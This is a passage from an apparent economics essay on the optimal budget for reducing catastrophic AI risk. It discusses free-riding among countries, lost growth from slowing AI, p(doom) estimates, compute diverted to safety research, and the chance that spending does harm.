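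Chevalier's point about other countries is harder to answer. If all spending lowers the same global risk, a purely self-interested United States should stop when total world spending reaches $270 billion, whoever pays. Each dollar Europe spends then reduces the best American contribution by about a dollar, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. Chevalier adds that if the United States restrained its own AI industry to reduce risk, some countries might respond by taking more risk. An agreement to share the cost would help with both problems, but the model has only one decision-maker, so it can't show how countries would reach such an agreement.

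### Costs that are not in the budget

The model assumes that spending more money reduces AI risk. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, objects that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If so, most of the cost of reducing the risk could be lost growth rather than research spending. Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, thinks the United States should be more comfortable with losing its bet on AI, because the investment amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth.

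How much consumption people would give up depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which is measured by θ. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept in exchange for AI that makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept a chance of about 45 per cent if θ is 1 and about 0.3 per cent if θ is 1.5. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, but they calculate only what removing the risk would be worth. A government that accepts their calculation would still need a returns curve to choose a budget.

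Gan measures how much service an AI company's customers lose when computing power moves to safety research. In the model, giving up 11.5 per cent of services during an 18-month period of rapid progress, about two months' worth, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk starts lower. Such a budget needs no new researchers and doesn't delay AI, but its benefit depends on the rate of learning that Gan chose.

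A large budget could also make things worse, because a government that had to spend $100 billion a year would struggle to fund only careful projects. On the logarithmic curve, the best budget is nearly proportional to the expected gain per doubling. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the spending does equally large harm instead, the expected gain falls from 5 to 2 per cent, and the best budget for a 1 per cent risk falls from $270 billion to about $110 billion. If the chance of harm reaches one half, the best budget is zero even on this curve.
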